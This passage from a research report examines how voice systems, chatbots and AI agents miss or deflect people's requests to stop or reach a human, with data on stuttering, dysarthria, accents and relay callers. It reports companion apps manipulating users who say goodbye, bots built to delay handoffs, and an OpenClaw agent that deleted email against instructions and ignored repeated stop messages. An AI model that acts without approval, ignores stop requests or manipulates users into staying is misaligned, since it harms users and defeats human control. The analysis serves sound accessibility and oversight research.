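The participants' preference for a person depended on the situation. When asked to choose between a grumpy human and a friendly machine, 42% chose the machine, 19% chose the human, and the rest had no preference. For sensitive matters, 65% preferred a person.

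Eighteen participants came back for a second session after trying a voice system at home. All of them said a system should slow down automatically if they kept asking it to repeat things. They did not want it to ask whether they would like a slower pace, because they would feel embarrassed and might not admit to needing one. Miller proposes systems that detect such difficulty and adapt to it.

The same embarrassment could easily affect exit requests, because asking for a person can feel like admitting defeat. Some callers may hang up instead, and others may only hint that they need help. This is an inference from what people said about speaking pace, since Miller did not ask them how they would request an operator.

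Everyone in the focus groups wanted to know from the start that they were speaking to a computer. All ten people in the group with less education said that "you are interacting with an automated system" would confuse them, and that the recording should instead say they were "talking to" a computer.

### How older and younger people talk to machines

Wolters and her colleagues at the University of Edinburgh studied wording directly. They asked 26 people aged 52 to 84 and 24 people aged 18 to 29 to book medical appointments by voice. Each person booked one appointment with each of nine versions of the system. The versions differed in how many options they offered at a time and whether they confirmed the caller's answers. Participants thought the system was automatic, but a hidden experimenter controlled it.

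The researchers transcribed 447 conversations and counted how often each person said "please", "thanks" or "goodbye", agreed in words other than "yes", volunteered information, or talked about the conversation itself. They then used cluster analysis to group people with similar counts, without taking age into account.

Users fell into two main groups. "Factual" users quickly adapted to the system and spoke to it efficiently. "Social" users tended to treat it like a human and did not change their style. One older participant, for example, opened with "Good morning" and confirmed an appointment with "That is correct", when "yes" would have been enough.

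Almost all the social users were older, but more than a third of the older participants were factual users. A company that used a customer's age to guess how they would talk to a machine would therefore often be wrong. The researchers concluded that systems should adapt to how a person behaves rather than to their age.

Gender and cognitive abilities did not predict which group a person belonged to. In Miller's tests, by contrast, memory was the best predictor of success with menus. The two studies suggest that how well callers cope with a menu is separate from whether they speak in a way that suits a machine, so a caller with an excellent memory may still say "Good morning" to a recording.

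Bost and Moore found in *An Analysis of Older Users' Interactions with Spoken Dialogue Systems* that polite wording was one of the main reasons older people's conversations in the Edinburgh recordings were longer. *Exploratory analysis of real personal emergency response call conversations* reports similar findings from the few studies of voice systems for the home. Older users said "please" and "thank you" more often and had more trouble adapting their speech. Speech recognizers also made more errors with older voices, and disability and accent can make this worse.

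None of the Edinburgh tasks called for an exit request, so what follows is a prediction. A factual user who wants to reach a person will probably say "operator" or "agent". A social user is more likely to say something like "I'm sorry to be a nuisance, but could I have a word with somebody?" A system with a short list of accepted phrases would probably not recognize this request. The experiment can't show how often such requests fail, because a human was listening to the users.

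Some users can learn a system's vocabulary. Wolters and her colleagues describe an experiment by Gödde and others (2008) in which 15 older and 16 younger people used a voice-controlled smart home. The older people completed fewer tasks and were less likely to use wording the system could understand, but they adapted their vocabulary when the system gave them help early in the conversation. Telling callers early how to ask for a person might work equally well, at least for those who are willing to ask.

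People's beliefs about a machine also matter, as AT&T found with its greetings. Wolters and her colleagues cite research showing that users are more likely to adopt a system's words if they think its understanding is limited. A natural, fluent voice could make callers less likely to do so, and software that still relies on a short list of phrases would then be more likely to miss their requests to stop or reach a person.

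### Voice assistants at home

Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater (2020), in *Use of Intelligent Voice Assistants by Older Adults with Low Technology Use*, put an Amazon Echo Dot, a smart speaker with the Alexa assistant, in the homes of seven people aged 65 to 83. None of them used a computer, smartphone or tablet daily. Over three weeks, the researchers collected usage logs and daily diary entries and conducted interviews.

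Most participants found the speaker easier to use than a computer, and all of them used it to look things up. But they had to remember commands that were unclear and inconsistent, and the device sometimes stopped listening before they had finished speaking. Callers in Miller's focus groups had also complained about being cut off.

Polite exit requests tend to put the important words late, so a system that stops listening too early can miss them. For example, one that stops after "possibly" in "I wonder whether I could possibly speak to someone" would not detect the request. The study did not test such sentences, and seven people are too few to show how common the problem is.

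It also predates voice assistants built on current language models. These may accept much looser wording, so users have fewer commands to remember, but they will still miss a request if the device stops listening too early.

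## Users with disabilities, accents or a second language

An exit phrase can fail because the system misrecognizes what the person said, or because the person can't find the phrase or say it in time. Better speech recognition solves only the first problem, so it doesn't help someone who can't recall the word "representative."

Researchers usually measure recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words the software adds, drops or gets wrong, divided by the number of words the speaker intended. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Add apples to my grocery list" being transcribed as "had had balls to my grocery list", which has three errors against six intended words, or a rate of 50%. The rate is only a rough guide to how often a system misses requests to stop or reach a person, because it counts a harmless error,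 such as dropping "please", the same as dropping "stop".

### Stuttering and systems that stop listening

Lea's team, at Apple, asked 91 people who stutter to record 121 voice-assistant commands each, in their own words. The results predate 2025 and are historical, but they show in detail how a system cuts people off. Software called an endpointer judges when a speaker has finished. Apple had set it to cut off about 3% of utterances from the general population. It cut off 23.8% of utterances from 41 participants with moderate or severe stutters, and more than half for seven of them. People with frequent blocks, in which speech stalls and often goes silent, tended to be cut off most.

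The researchers then made the endpointer wait longer, using settings based on speakers with different degrees of stuttering.

| Endpointer setting | Utterances cut off | Median delay after the speaker finishes |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

Two seconds hardly matter to a caller who wants an employee, but an agent could delete several more files in that time.

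In a survey of 61 people who stutter, the same team found that 41% felt voice assistants always or often cut them off. One participant wrote of a smart speaker: "It creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse." Some phones let users hold down a button while speaking instead of relying on the endpointer to detect when they have finished. All 27 participants who had such a device rated the button useful.

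People who stutter still report that assistants stop listening during blocks, repetitions and long pauses. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) heard this repeatedly when they surveyed 40 people who stutter for *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*. About 42% did not use voice AI tools at all, and most said their stuttering got much worse in formal or high-pressure situations. Trying to stop an agent that is deleting the wrong files is presumably a high-pressure situation, so error rates from calm recording sessions may be too low for urgent requests to stop or reach a person.

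Even when a system lets the speaker finish, it may get the words wrong. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) tested 11 openly available speech recognizers on 3,430 clips of interviews with people who stutter. Measured against the words the speakers meant to say, the best recognizer had a word error rate of 13.85%, and eight of the 11 had rates above 25%.

They also scored each recognizer against the sounds people actually produced, including repetitions. The recognizer that ranked first on this measure ranked fifth at recovering the intended words. The choice of recognizer could therefore affect whether a spoken request to stop or reach a person works. If a faithful transcript of a stuttered "stop" reads "st st stop", a system that requires an exact match rejects it, while one that searches for keywords finds "stop".

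An assistant can sometimes choose the right action even when it transcribes some words incorrectly. In Lea's older tests, the average word error rate for people with severe stutters was 49.2%, but the assistant picked the wrong action for only 18.4% of their commands.

### Dysarthria

Dysarthria is slurred or imprecise speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles. It can result from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on 732 recordings from eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS.

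| Severity | Speakers | Word error rate, best service | Word error rate, worst service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

The averages cover few speakers and obscure large differences between them. Among the four people with severe dysarthria, each speaker's mean across services ranged from 49.3% to 77.5%. The recordings came from head-mounted microphones, and results over a telephone line would probably be worse.

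For severe dysarthria, the four services that used language models with direct audio input did no better than ordinary recognizers, although such models might be expected to guess a garbled word from its context. GPT-4o sometimes switched to another language, and instructing it to transcribe the English verbatim lowered its error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may do better.

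Speech recognition has improved more slowly for people with dysarthria than for other speakers. According to *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025), the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech between 2008 and 2023, compared with a factor of five for people without dysarthria.

### Accents

The average gap between British accents is now small on most recognizers. Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, recorded 90 people asking everyday banking questions and ran the recordings through 11 recognizer setups, with and without added noise. In ten of the 11, the best and worst accent groups were at most 3.3 percentage points apart. The remaining setup had a word error rate of 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else. A bank using that setup could easily miss the problem if it checked only the average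 across its customers.

The researchers, who work at the British bank NatWest, then passed each transcript to a language model with tools. One speaker asked the assistant to list purchases above a certain amount, but the recognizer transcribed the opening words, "List purchases", as "This purchase is". Without the verb, the model took no action. An exit request such as "Stop the payment" depends on its verb in the same way. But when other people were talking loudly in the background and one recognizer had a word error rate of 49.8%, the model still made the right tool call 67% of the time because the important words were transcribed correctly.

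Elsewhere the differences between accents are larger. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) reports average word error rates as low as 12–18% for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but above 25% on many systems for West and North African accents. Most models had error rates above 40% on African names, numbers and financial voice commands. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) covers 14 English accents in role-played customer calls, which are closer to the setting of an exit request. Even recognizers with good averages had a large gap between their best and worst accents.

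Typing avoids these errors for people who can type. In *τ-Voice* (2026), voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio, while GPT-5, which has since been superseded, completed 85% in text. Accents explain only part of that difference, because speech agents also have less time to reason.

### Do these tests cover "stop" and "agent"?

Speech datasets for these users mostly leave out short exit requests. Alsayegh and Masood removed every utterance shorter than three words, including, by their own example, "yes, no, or stop". Their collection went from 3,154 recordings to 732, and most of the discarded ones were single words or short phrases. The choice made sense for a study of connected speech, but it removed the recordings most like an exit request.

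*Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) used recordings of 449 separate English words. A recognizer with no special training had an error rate of about 42% on five dysarthric speakers it had not encountered before. That figure covers the whole word list, not any one command.

Whether a speech recognizer makes more errors on short commands than on ordinary speech depends on its training. Gong, Xue and colleagues (2024) recorded 70 Mandarin speakers who stutter for *AS-70*. The general-purpose recognizer Whisper got 46.85% of characters wrong in read voice commands and 17.83% in conversation. After training on stuttered speech, its error rate on commands fell to 5.74%, although the training recordings contained the same commands as the test. The researchers had also encouraged participants to stutter deliberately while reading, so these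 commands may not sound like everyday ones.

In *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Whisper on recordings of people with Parkinson's disease. To avoid the problem of repeated commands, they tested it on other people and other sentences. Its word error rate was 7.92% for digital-assistant commands and 19.29% for spontaneous speech.

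A likely explanation is that a short command gives a general-purpose recognizer little context, while a recognizer trained for commands has fewer plausible words to choose from. A fixed list of exit words could therefore help a system recognize what someone with dysarthria is saying, if they know the words and can say them. But it also puts anyone who would phrase the request differently at a disadvantage.

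Some older projects recorded commands for leaving. The *EasyCall corpus* (2021) contains 37 Italian telephone commands spoken by 31 people with dysarthria. The developers added one of these commands, "esci da rubrica" (roughly "exit contacts"), only in the second version. *Optimizing Dysarthria Wake-Up Word Spotting* (2024) describes a competition on recognizing the short phrases that start a voice assistant. An equivalent test of the words that stop one would be just as feasible.

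### Finding and producing the words

People with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain injury, may know what they want but be unable to find the word for it. Someone trying to say "representative" may instead say "the, the person, the lady". Switching to a chatbot may not help, because aphasia often affects reading and writing too. People with dementia and older callers with weaker memory may forget the announced exit phrase before they need it. Someone with an intellectual disability may not realize that "agent" or "representative" means a human.

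These predictions are based on how the conditions affect language and memory, not on tests of exits. Lea and colleagues mention earlier research on the difficulties people with aphasia have with speech input, and Tobias (2000), in *TTY Access to Voice Services*, quotes a finding by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, that menus can move too fast for people with learning disabilities. Both sources describe difficulty using a voice system, rather than difficulty leaving it. To learn about exits, researchers would have to give people with these conditions a task that the system can't complete and record how they try to get help.

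Second-language speakers may carry over the politeness habits of their first language. Linguists call this pragmatic transfer. A Chinese speaker used to making requests with a bare imperative, for example, might tell an English-language system "Transfer me to a person", which is very easy to recognize. Speakers whose first language calls for an apology and an explanation before a request may well have more trouble.

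Tobias notes that deaf people who grew up with American Sign Language may type English that reflects its vocabulary and grammar, so a phrase list compiled from native English speakers' messages could miss their requests.

Learners who hesitate while speaking may also have the end of a request cut off. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites research showing that second-language learners produce fillers such as "um" at more than twice the rate of native speakers. Lea's participants who used more fillers tended to be cut off more often, though none were recruited as language learners.

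### Callers who use a relay service

Deaf people, and some people whose speech is hard to understand, have long used text telephones (TTYs), which send typed messages over a phone line. To call someone without a TTY, they go through a relay service, where an assistant reads their typed words aloud and types back what the other person says.

This arrangement adds a delay that a recorded menu doesn't allow for. The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2000) required assistants to alert callers to a recorded menu and to record its messages. As Tobias quotes the order, menus gave information too fast for relay users to respond in time, and some users had to call several times in a row to get through one menu. Some callers explained an entire menu to the assistant before the call began, which works only if the caller already knows the menu.

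In its commentary on *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in State and Local Government Services* (2010), the Department of Justice reported that automated phone systems often disconnected relay calls. Advocates asked for a way to bypass these systems and reach a live person. The department declined to require one, but it ruled that any existing option to reach a person must accept relay calls. A companion rule for businesses, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability by Public Accommodations* (2010), requires automated phone systems to work with relay services in real time.

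Both agencies relied on public comments rather than counts of failed calls, and the technology has changed since then. The FCC's *Analog Telecommunications Relay Service Modernization* (2026) proposes to stop requiring states to offer TTY relay, in favor of internet-based services. In June 2026 the Accessibility Organizations (2026), a group of deaf and blind organizations, asked the FCC to require direct video calling for customer service, which would let signers talk to an employee without an assistant in between.

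### A long phrase and a five-second limit

Suppose a bank's phone line plays this recording: "To reach a person, say 'I would like to speak to a customer service representative.'" It then listens for five seconds and accepts only that exact wording.

At 150 words a minute, the ten-word phrase takes four seconds, so most callers have one second to spare. A caller who stutters needs six seconds if they have a single two-second block, and a caller with dysarthria who speaks at half the usual speed needs eight.

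A TTY shows at most 60 words a minute, so the 15-word recording takes at least 15 seconds to appear on a caller's display. The recording ends after six seconds and the system stops listening after 11, before the caller can finish reading.

Removing the time limit would still leave the other barriers. Suppose a caller who stutters has an 80% chance of remembering the phrase and a 95% chance of having each word recognized, and that the endpointer cuts off 23.8% of attempts, as in Lea's older tests. If these risks are independent, the chance of success is

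0.80 × 0.762 × 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.36.

If the accepted phrase is "agent" and the other numbers stay the same, it rises to about 58%. The real difference would probably be larger, because one word is easier to remember and leaves less time for a block.

Three attempts at the long phrase would probably get fewer than about three-quarters of such callers through. That figure assumes each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of the others, but a caller who has forgotten the phrase will fail all three times, and one who feels rushed may stutter more on each try.

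## How deployed chatbots catch, miss and deflect requests to leave

Many chatbots still depend on a phrase list, although customers who type don't face speech recognition or a five-second limit. Companies rarely explain what makes their chatbots transfer a customer to a person, but chatbot software vendors publish setup instructions, and their clients discuss problems on support forums.

### Phrase lists and trained intents

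Genesys sells call-center software with a built-in list of phrases for reaching a person. In *Update chat transfer trigger word*, an undated thread on its developer forum, a business complained that only the word "agent" worked, and that "transfer me" and "customer service" did not. Genesys replied with more than 100 example phrases. "Customer service" was not among them, and "transfer" appeared only in longer phrases such as "transfer to manager". The software builds the list by combining words, which probably explains entries such as "transferred with agent" and "redirect me with human" that few customers would type.

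The list had gaps in other languages too. Dupire (2024), in *how to enhance the base for "enable agent escalation" function*, reported that a French bot offered a transfer for "je veux parler à une personne" (I want to talk to a person) but not for "je veux parler à un humain" (a human), which Dupire believed was the most common wording. Lieverse (2025), in *Agent escalation phrases in voice and digital bot flows*, found a Dutch entry that means roughly "put through to fox expert", which Genesys confirmed was a mistranslation. Businesses could not edit the list themselves, and in November 2025 Lieverse still had to open a support case for each missing phrase.

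The list can also cause unwanted transfers. In *Knowledge Vs Intent*, VanWie (2025) raised a problem with the word "manager", and a Genesys engineer explained that it is one of the trigger phrases. Someone who asks a workplace bot "Can my manager approve this?" could therefore be transferred to an agent. The only remedy was to switch off the built-in detection and train a "talk to agent" intent instead.

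A trained intent also makes errors. Shaikh (2025), in *Agent Escalation Phrases*, described a company that tried one, got too many false matches, and went back to searching messages for "agent", "real person" and a growing list of other strings. A forum moderator suggested a pattern that requires two listed words, such as "talk" followed by "human". That pattern misses "I need an agent" and "Could I talk to someone?" but matches "Can a support agent see my password?" Shaikh then tried a trained intent again. It scored "How to build website" at 0.589 as a request for an agent, and the bot asked the user to confirm, although Shaikh had set the confirmation threshold at 0.70.

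A bot can also offer to connect a customer to a person without recognizing a request for one. LivePerson's *Why use an Auto Escalation dialog?* describes a yes/no question about whether the customer wants to speak to a human agent, which appears when the bot's fallback replies are not helping. This could help a customer whose hint the bot doesn't understand, but not one whose hint it misclassifies, because the bot then gives no fallback reply.

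### When the bot is waiting for an order number

Some bots recognize a request for a person at one point in a conversation and miss the same words a moment later. Genesys warned of this in the thread about trigger words. Its bots use an action named "Ask for Slot" to collect specific pieces of information, called slots. During that action, the bot checks the reply for the information it needs, but not against the trained intents.

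Suppose a shop has switched off the built-in phrases and trained its own agent intent. A customer who opens with "Can I talk to someone?" gets a transfer. Another customer first reports a missing parcel, so the bot asks for the order number. The customer replies, "I don't have it, can I talk to someone?" The bot looks for an order number in the reply, finds none, and does not use the agent intent, however well the shop has trained it.

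| Setup | At an open question | While waiting for an order number |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in phrases only | Catches listed phrases | Catches listed phrases |
| Trained intent only | Catches phrases similar to its examples | Misses every request for a person |
| Both | Catches either kind | Catches listed phrases only |

The entries for the built-in phrases are based on Genesys's description, which presents the problem as a drawback of switching those phrases off. Genesys may have changed the software since then, though in September 2025 Shaikh was still struggling to connect a slot to an intent.

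The gap matters because customers often want a person when they don't have the information the bot asks for. Manning's *Reducing opt-outs*, a chapter from a handbook on conversational AI, lists this among the usual reasons people ask for a human partway through a conversation. A shop that tests only the opening question would miss the problem.

### Plain-language rules

Businesses can instruct language-model agents in ordinary sentences instead of phrase lists. Fin, an AI agent from the software company Intercom, by default hands the conversation to a person when a customer clearly asks for a human, shows strong frustration or gets stuck in a loop, according to Fin's *How to automatically escalate conversations*.

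According to Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, some messages, such as a customer asking how to contact support, lead Fin to offer a human teammate rather than transfer the customer immediately. Businesses can add plain-language "guidance" and stricter rules based on customer data.

Guidance can cover situations that no phrase list anticipates, but the model may not always follow it. Intercom warns that its chatbot Fin may disregard guidance against a handover when a customer clearly asks for a human. Klaviyo's *How to configure escalation rules* describes software that checks each message against the rules before the AI generates anything, and sends the customer straight to a person if a rule matches. These rules can only add handoffs, not block them.

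### Requests that companies choose to delay

Some bots recognize a request for a person but deliberately delay the transfer. Vonage's *Boosting Chatbot ROI* (2024) teaches developers how to build this delay, using a pizza shop's telephone bot as the example. The first two times a caller asks for a human, the bot suggests that the virtual assistant can help and asks again what the caller wants. It transfers the caller on the third request. Callers who have already completed a task, such as placing an order, are transferred the first time they ask.

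Each request counts only if the classifier recognizes it. If it has an independent 80% chance of recognizing each one, about half of callers (0.8³ ≈ 51%) will get through on their third try. Vonage's tutorial also sets the count to 1 when a caller says something broad, such as "help". Vonage means this as credit for trying, but a caller who has already asked for a person twice drops from 2 to 1 and then has to ask twice more instead of once.

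Vonage says the method cut requests for agents by "up to 30%" in live systems. That figure doesn't distinguish callers the bot helped from callers who hung up.

Intercom customers have looked for similar methods. In *Customers just asking "agent" without giving Fin a chance*, André W (2026) asked how to make Fin, Intercom's bot, find out more and try to answer before escalating. Intercom has a setting that asks for information before a handover, but André W's bot asked its question and then transferred the customer without waiting for the answer. Another user shared guidance that told Fin to ask politely why the customer was writing, but not to offer a transfer, acknowledge that the customer wanted one, or suggest that answering would lead to one. The user said Fin sometimes ignored these instructions.

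Businesses have sensible reasons to ask a question before transferring a customer. A message containing only "agent" doesn't show which team should take it, and the bot may answer a simple question faster. Employees are expensive, and while they answer routine questions they can't help people with harder problems. Manning adds that many people ask for a human at once because an earlier bot let them down or because they assume their problem is too complicated. It advises businesses to find out what customers need, offer self-service if the bot can handle it, and transfer them if it can't, if the matter is sensitive, or if they insist.

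Manning reports that a utility company used these methods to keep 38% of the customers who asked for a person immediately and whose problem the bot could handle. The share of conversations completed rose from 27% to 30%. Whether that is a good result depends on how many such customers there were. If they made up 8% of conversations, the bot kept about 3% of all conversations, so nearly all the customers who stayed could have finished their task. If they made up 40%, the bot kept about 15%, and only about one in five of those who stayed could have finished.

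Other businesses have nobody to transfer customers to. *Overriding Agent Escalation Handover Event Handling* (Eric_Allen, 2021) describes a Genesys bot that was meant only to answer common questions. Eric_Allen wanted to override the bot's built-in detection of agent requests. In the meantime, the bot told customers who asked for an agent to phone the call center, which added a step but let them know where to find a person.

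When a bot asks "What is this about?" before a transfer, the customer has to send one extra message. If the bot's guidance forbids it to acknowledge the request, the customer can end up sending many more. They can't tell that the bot has understood, and may go on trying "human", "person" and "representative" as if the wording were the problem.

### The time cost of a late handoff

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much time an AI agent saves on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise a language-model agent that handled standard problems, and 345 others to handle every chat themselves. Monitoring software passed a chat to the worker if it detected signs of frustration or a problem the agent couldn't handle. Workers could also step in on their own judgment.

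The researchers matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that a worker had handled from the start.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Length, compared with a worker alone | Customer rating (1–5) | Repeat contact within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handoff | 35.0% | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
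| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | 50% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points higher |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points lower (weak evidence) |

Wang and colleagues report the coefficients of a logarithmic model as if they were percentages, such as 64.6% for chats with no handoff. The table gives chat lengths based on the actual changes those coefficients imply. A chat that would take a worker 462 seconds, the average across the whole experiment, would take the agent alone about four minutes. If the customer became frustrated first, the chat would last more than eleven and a half minutes.

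These results partly support the businesses' case. Chats that the agent finished alone took about half the time, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. But the minority of customers who left a rating scored those chats much lower. The researchers suspect that the way the agent communicated caused the lower ratings.

The figure for frustrated customers is harder to interpret. The matched chats began similarly, but the agent's chats were in this group because they later went badly, and many of the workers' chats presumably did not. Some of the extra 50% therefore reflects difficult conversations rather than the handoff. Handoffs for frustration also tended to come late, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages (8.9 on average, against about 10 in the other handoffs) and took less initiative. Earlier handoffs might have gone better, but the experiment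 did not randomize their timing.

The study has no category for customers who asked for a person. Someone who typed "agent" could be in any row of the table, including the first row if the system ignored the request and the customer gave up. So the 48% saving doesn't measure the benefit of deflecting people who want a human. To measure that, a company could randomly assign customers who ask for a person to either an immediate transfer or a few questions first, then compare how many in each group solved their problem and how long it took.

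### Bank customers in "doom loops"

In June 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, published *Chatbots in consumer finance*, which drew on complaints from the public and a review of the market. All ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, and about 37% of the US population had interacted with a bank's chatbot in 2022.

The CFPB found that some bots recognize a dispute only if the customer uses particular words or syntax. It compared them to a command line, where users must know the right command, and noted that this is especially hard for people with limited English. A customer who writes "I never bought this" may be disputing a charge as clearly as one who uses the word "dispute", but such a bot could fail to open a case.

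The report also describes "doom loops", in which a bot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person. One cardholder, whose payment was due that day, wrote in 2022 that the virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles". The cardholder expected to pay a late fee as a result. Another person had received a debt collection notice from a company where they had no account, and the company's chat kept telling them to log in.

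The CFPB acknowledged that chatbots can handle basic questions and save banks roughly $0.70 per interaction. But it argued that competition may not correct bad service, because customers discover how hard it is to reach a person only after signing up, and often can't choose their mortgage servicer. The report was not a legal interpretation and imposed no obligations on banks.

In 2023 much of the industry still used simple bots with menus or keywords, and banks were only beginning to adopt language models. Agents such as Fin now accept much looser wording, but the Genesys complaints from 2024 and 2025 show that some systems still use phrase lists. A better model also doesn't help a customer if the business has set it to hold back the transfer. These examples come from general customer service, so they don't show how common either problem is at banks today.

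### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps have a different reason to resist an exit. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer. A goodbye signals that someone is about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found that people say goodbye more often in long conversations, with the rate passing 50% in the longest ones they examined.

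The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Replies to the goodbye were manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. These five rates average 37%, the figure reported earlier, or 31% with Flourish included. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so some replies may come from how a character was written rather than from a company's decision to keep users talking.

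They then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie, sent a farewell, and got one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A plea not to abandon Jessie | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
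| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The most effective reply kept people in the chat about six times as long as an ordinary goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of "up to 14×", is close to the ratio for the number of messages, not the time spent. Participants said goodbye when instructed to, not because they had decided to leave, so someone who needed to be elsewhere might well ignore the reply.

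In 75.4% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers coded, the participant said again that they wanted to leave, so many of the extra messages that look like engagement were repeated exit requests. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", but enjoyment did not.

In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to quit the app or criticize it to others. The plea and the arm-grabbing raised both ratings sharply compared with a neutral reply. The "one more thing" reply raised neither, although it had kept people longest. A company or regulator that relied on complaints would probably hear about the crude tactics but miss the most effective one.

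### Why nobody can calculate a rate from this

Setup instructions can show that a failure is possible and how it happens. For example, anyone who understands the "Ask for Slot" action can predict which requests a bot will miss. Complaints show that real people have run into such failures, and sometimes what they lost as a result. Neither source shows how many bots use a given setting or how many customers tried to leave.

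The people who write in are also unusual. Businesses post on forums because something has broken, and a bank customer who complains to a regulator has more time or more at stake than one who closes the chat. Customers who reached a person on the first try have little reason to write.

A company can also misread its own records. Genesys bots log the reason "AgentRequestedByUser" only when the built-in detection recognizes a request. Suppose 1,000 customers ask for a person and the bot recognizes 600 of them. If an update lowers that number to 400, logged requests for an agent will fall by a third, and a manager could easily conclude that the bot is answering more questions.

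## An agent that did not stop: the OpenClaw inbox deletion

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting her mail anyway and continued after three messages telling it not to.

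The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts of February 23 and described her screenshot. The same request had worked on what Yue called her "toy inbox". Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software replaces a long conversation with a summary because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. According to Yue, the agent lost the instruction to wait during compaction.

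The agent then ran commands to delete mail in bulk. A comment in one of them read "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list. At 6:00 PM Yue wrote, "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing". She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and Yue had to run to her Mac mini to stop it.

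Accounts of the damage differ. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes an agent that "reportedly tried to delete" them. The posts that Willison reproduced give no number. The word "trash" suggests the agent moved messages to the trash folder, so Yue may have been able to recover them.

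### How the instruction to wait got lost

Yue's explanation is plausible, because researchers have since produced the same failure on purpose. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails and told it to suggest deletions but "don't act until I tell you to". The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), software compacted it into a summary, and a script told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion. The researchers made 20 summaries this way and continued from each one five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Continue".

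The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterward it deleted email in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so losing the instruction explains much of the problem but not all of it. In one of those 13 sessions, the agent asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. These rates are less precise than 100 sessions would suggest, because five sessions shared each summary.

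An instruction given at the start of a long conversation is especially likely to be lost in compaction. In another of the team's tests, with the same model writing the summaries, 36% of instructions in the user's first message survived, compared with 80% of those in the last message before compaction.

None of this explains why the agent kept going after Yue objected. Wang and colleagues never sent their agent a message asking it to stop.

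### Six words that would have worked

OpenClaw's harness checked each incoming message for a stop request. The code change that repaired this check, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, also shows the old version. The old version trimmed spaces from both ends of the message, converted it to lower case, and checked whether the result was one of six entries: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". A separate comparison accepted the typed command "/stop".

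"Do not do that" becomes "do not do that", which is not one of the six. "Stop don't do anything" becomes "stop don't do anything", which begins with a listed word but fails because the check compares the whole message. "STOP OPENCLAW" becomes "stop openclaw". The capitals don't matter, but the added name prevents a match. Yue's question at 6:00 doesn't match either, and no sensible stop list would include it, although a person deleting someone's mail would probably take it as a hint to pause.

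If Yue had typed only "stop" or "wait", the check would have recognized it. It would have missed "Stop!" because the old code did not remove punctuation. People often add to a request to make it clearer or more forceful, but any addition to a listed word prevented a match.

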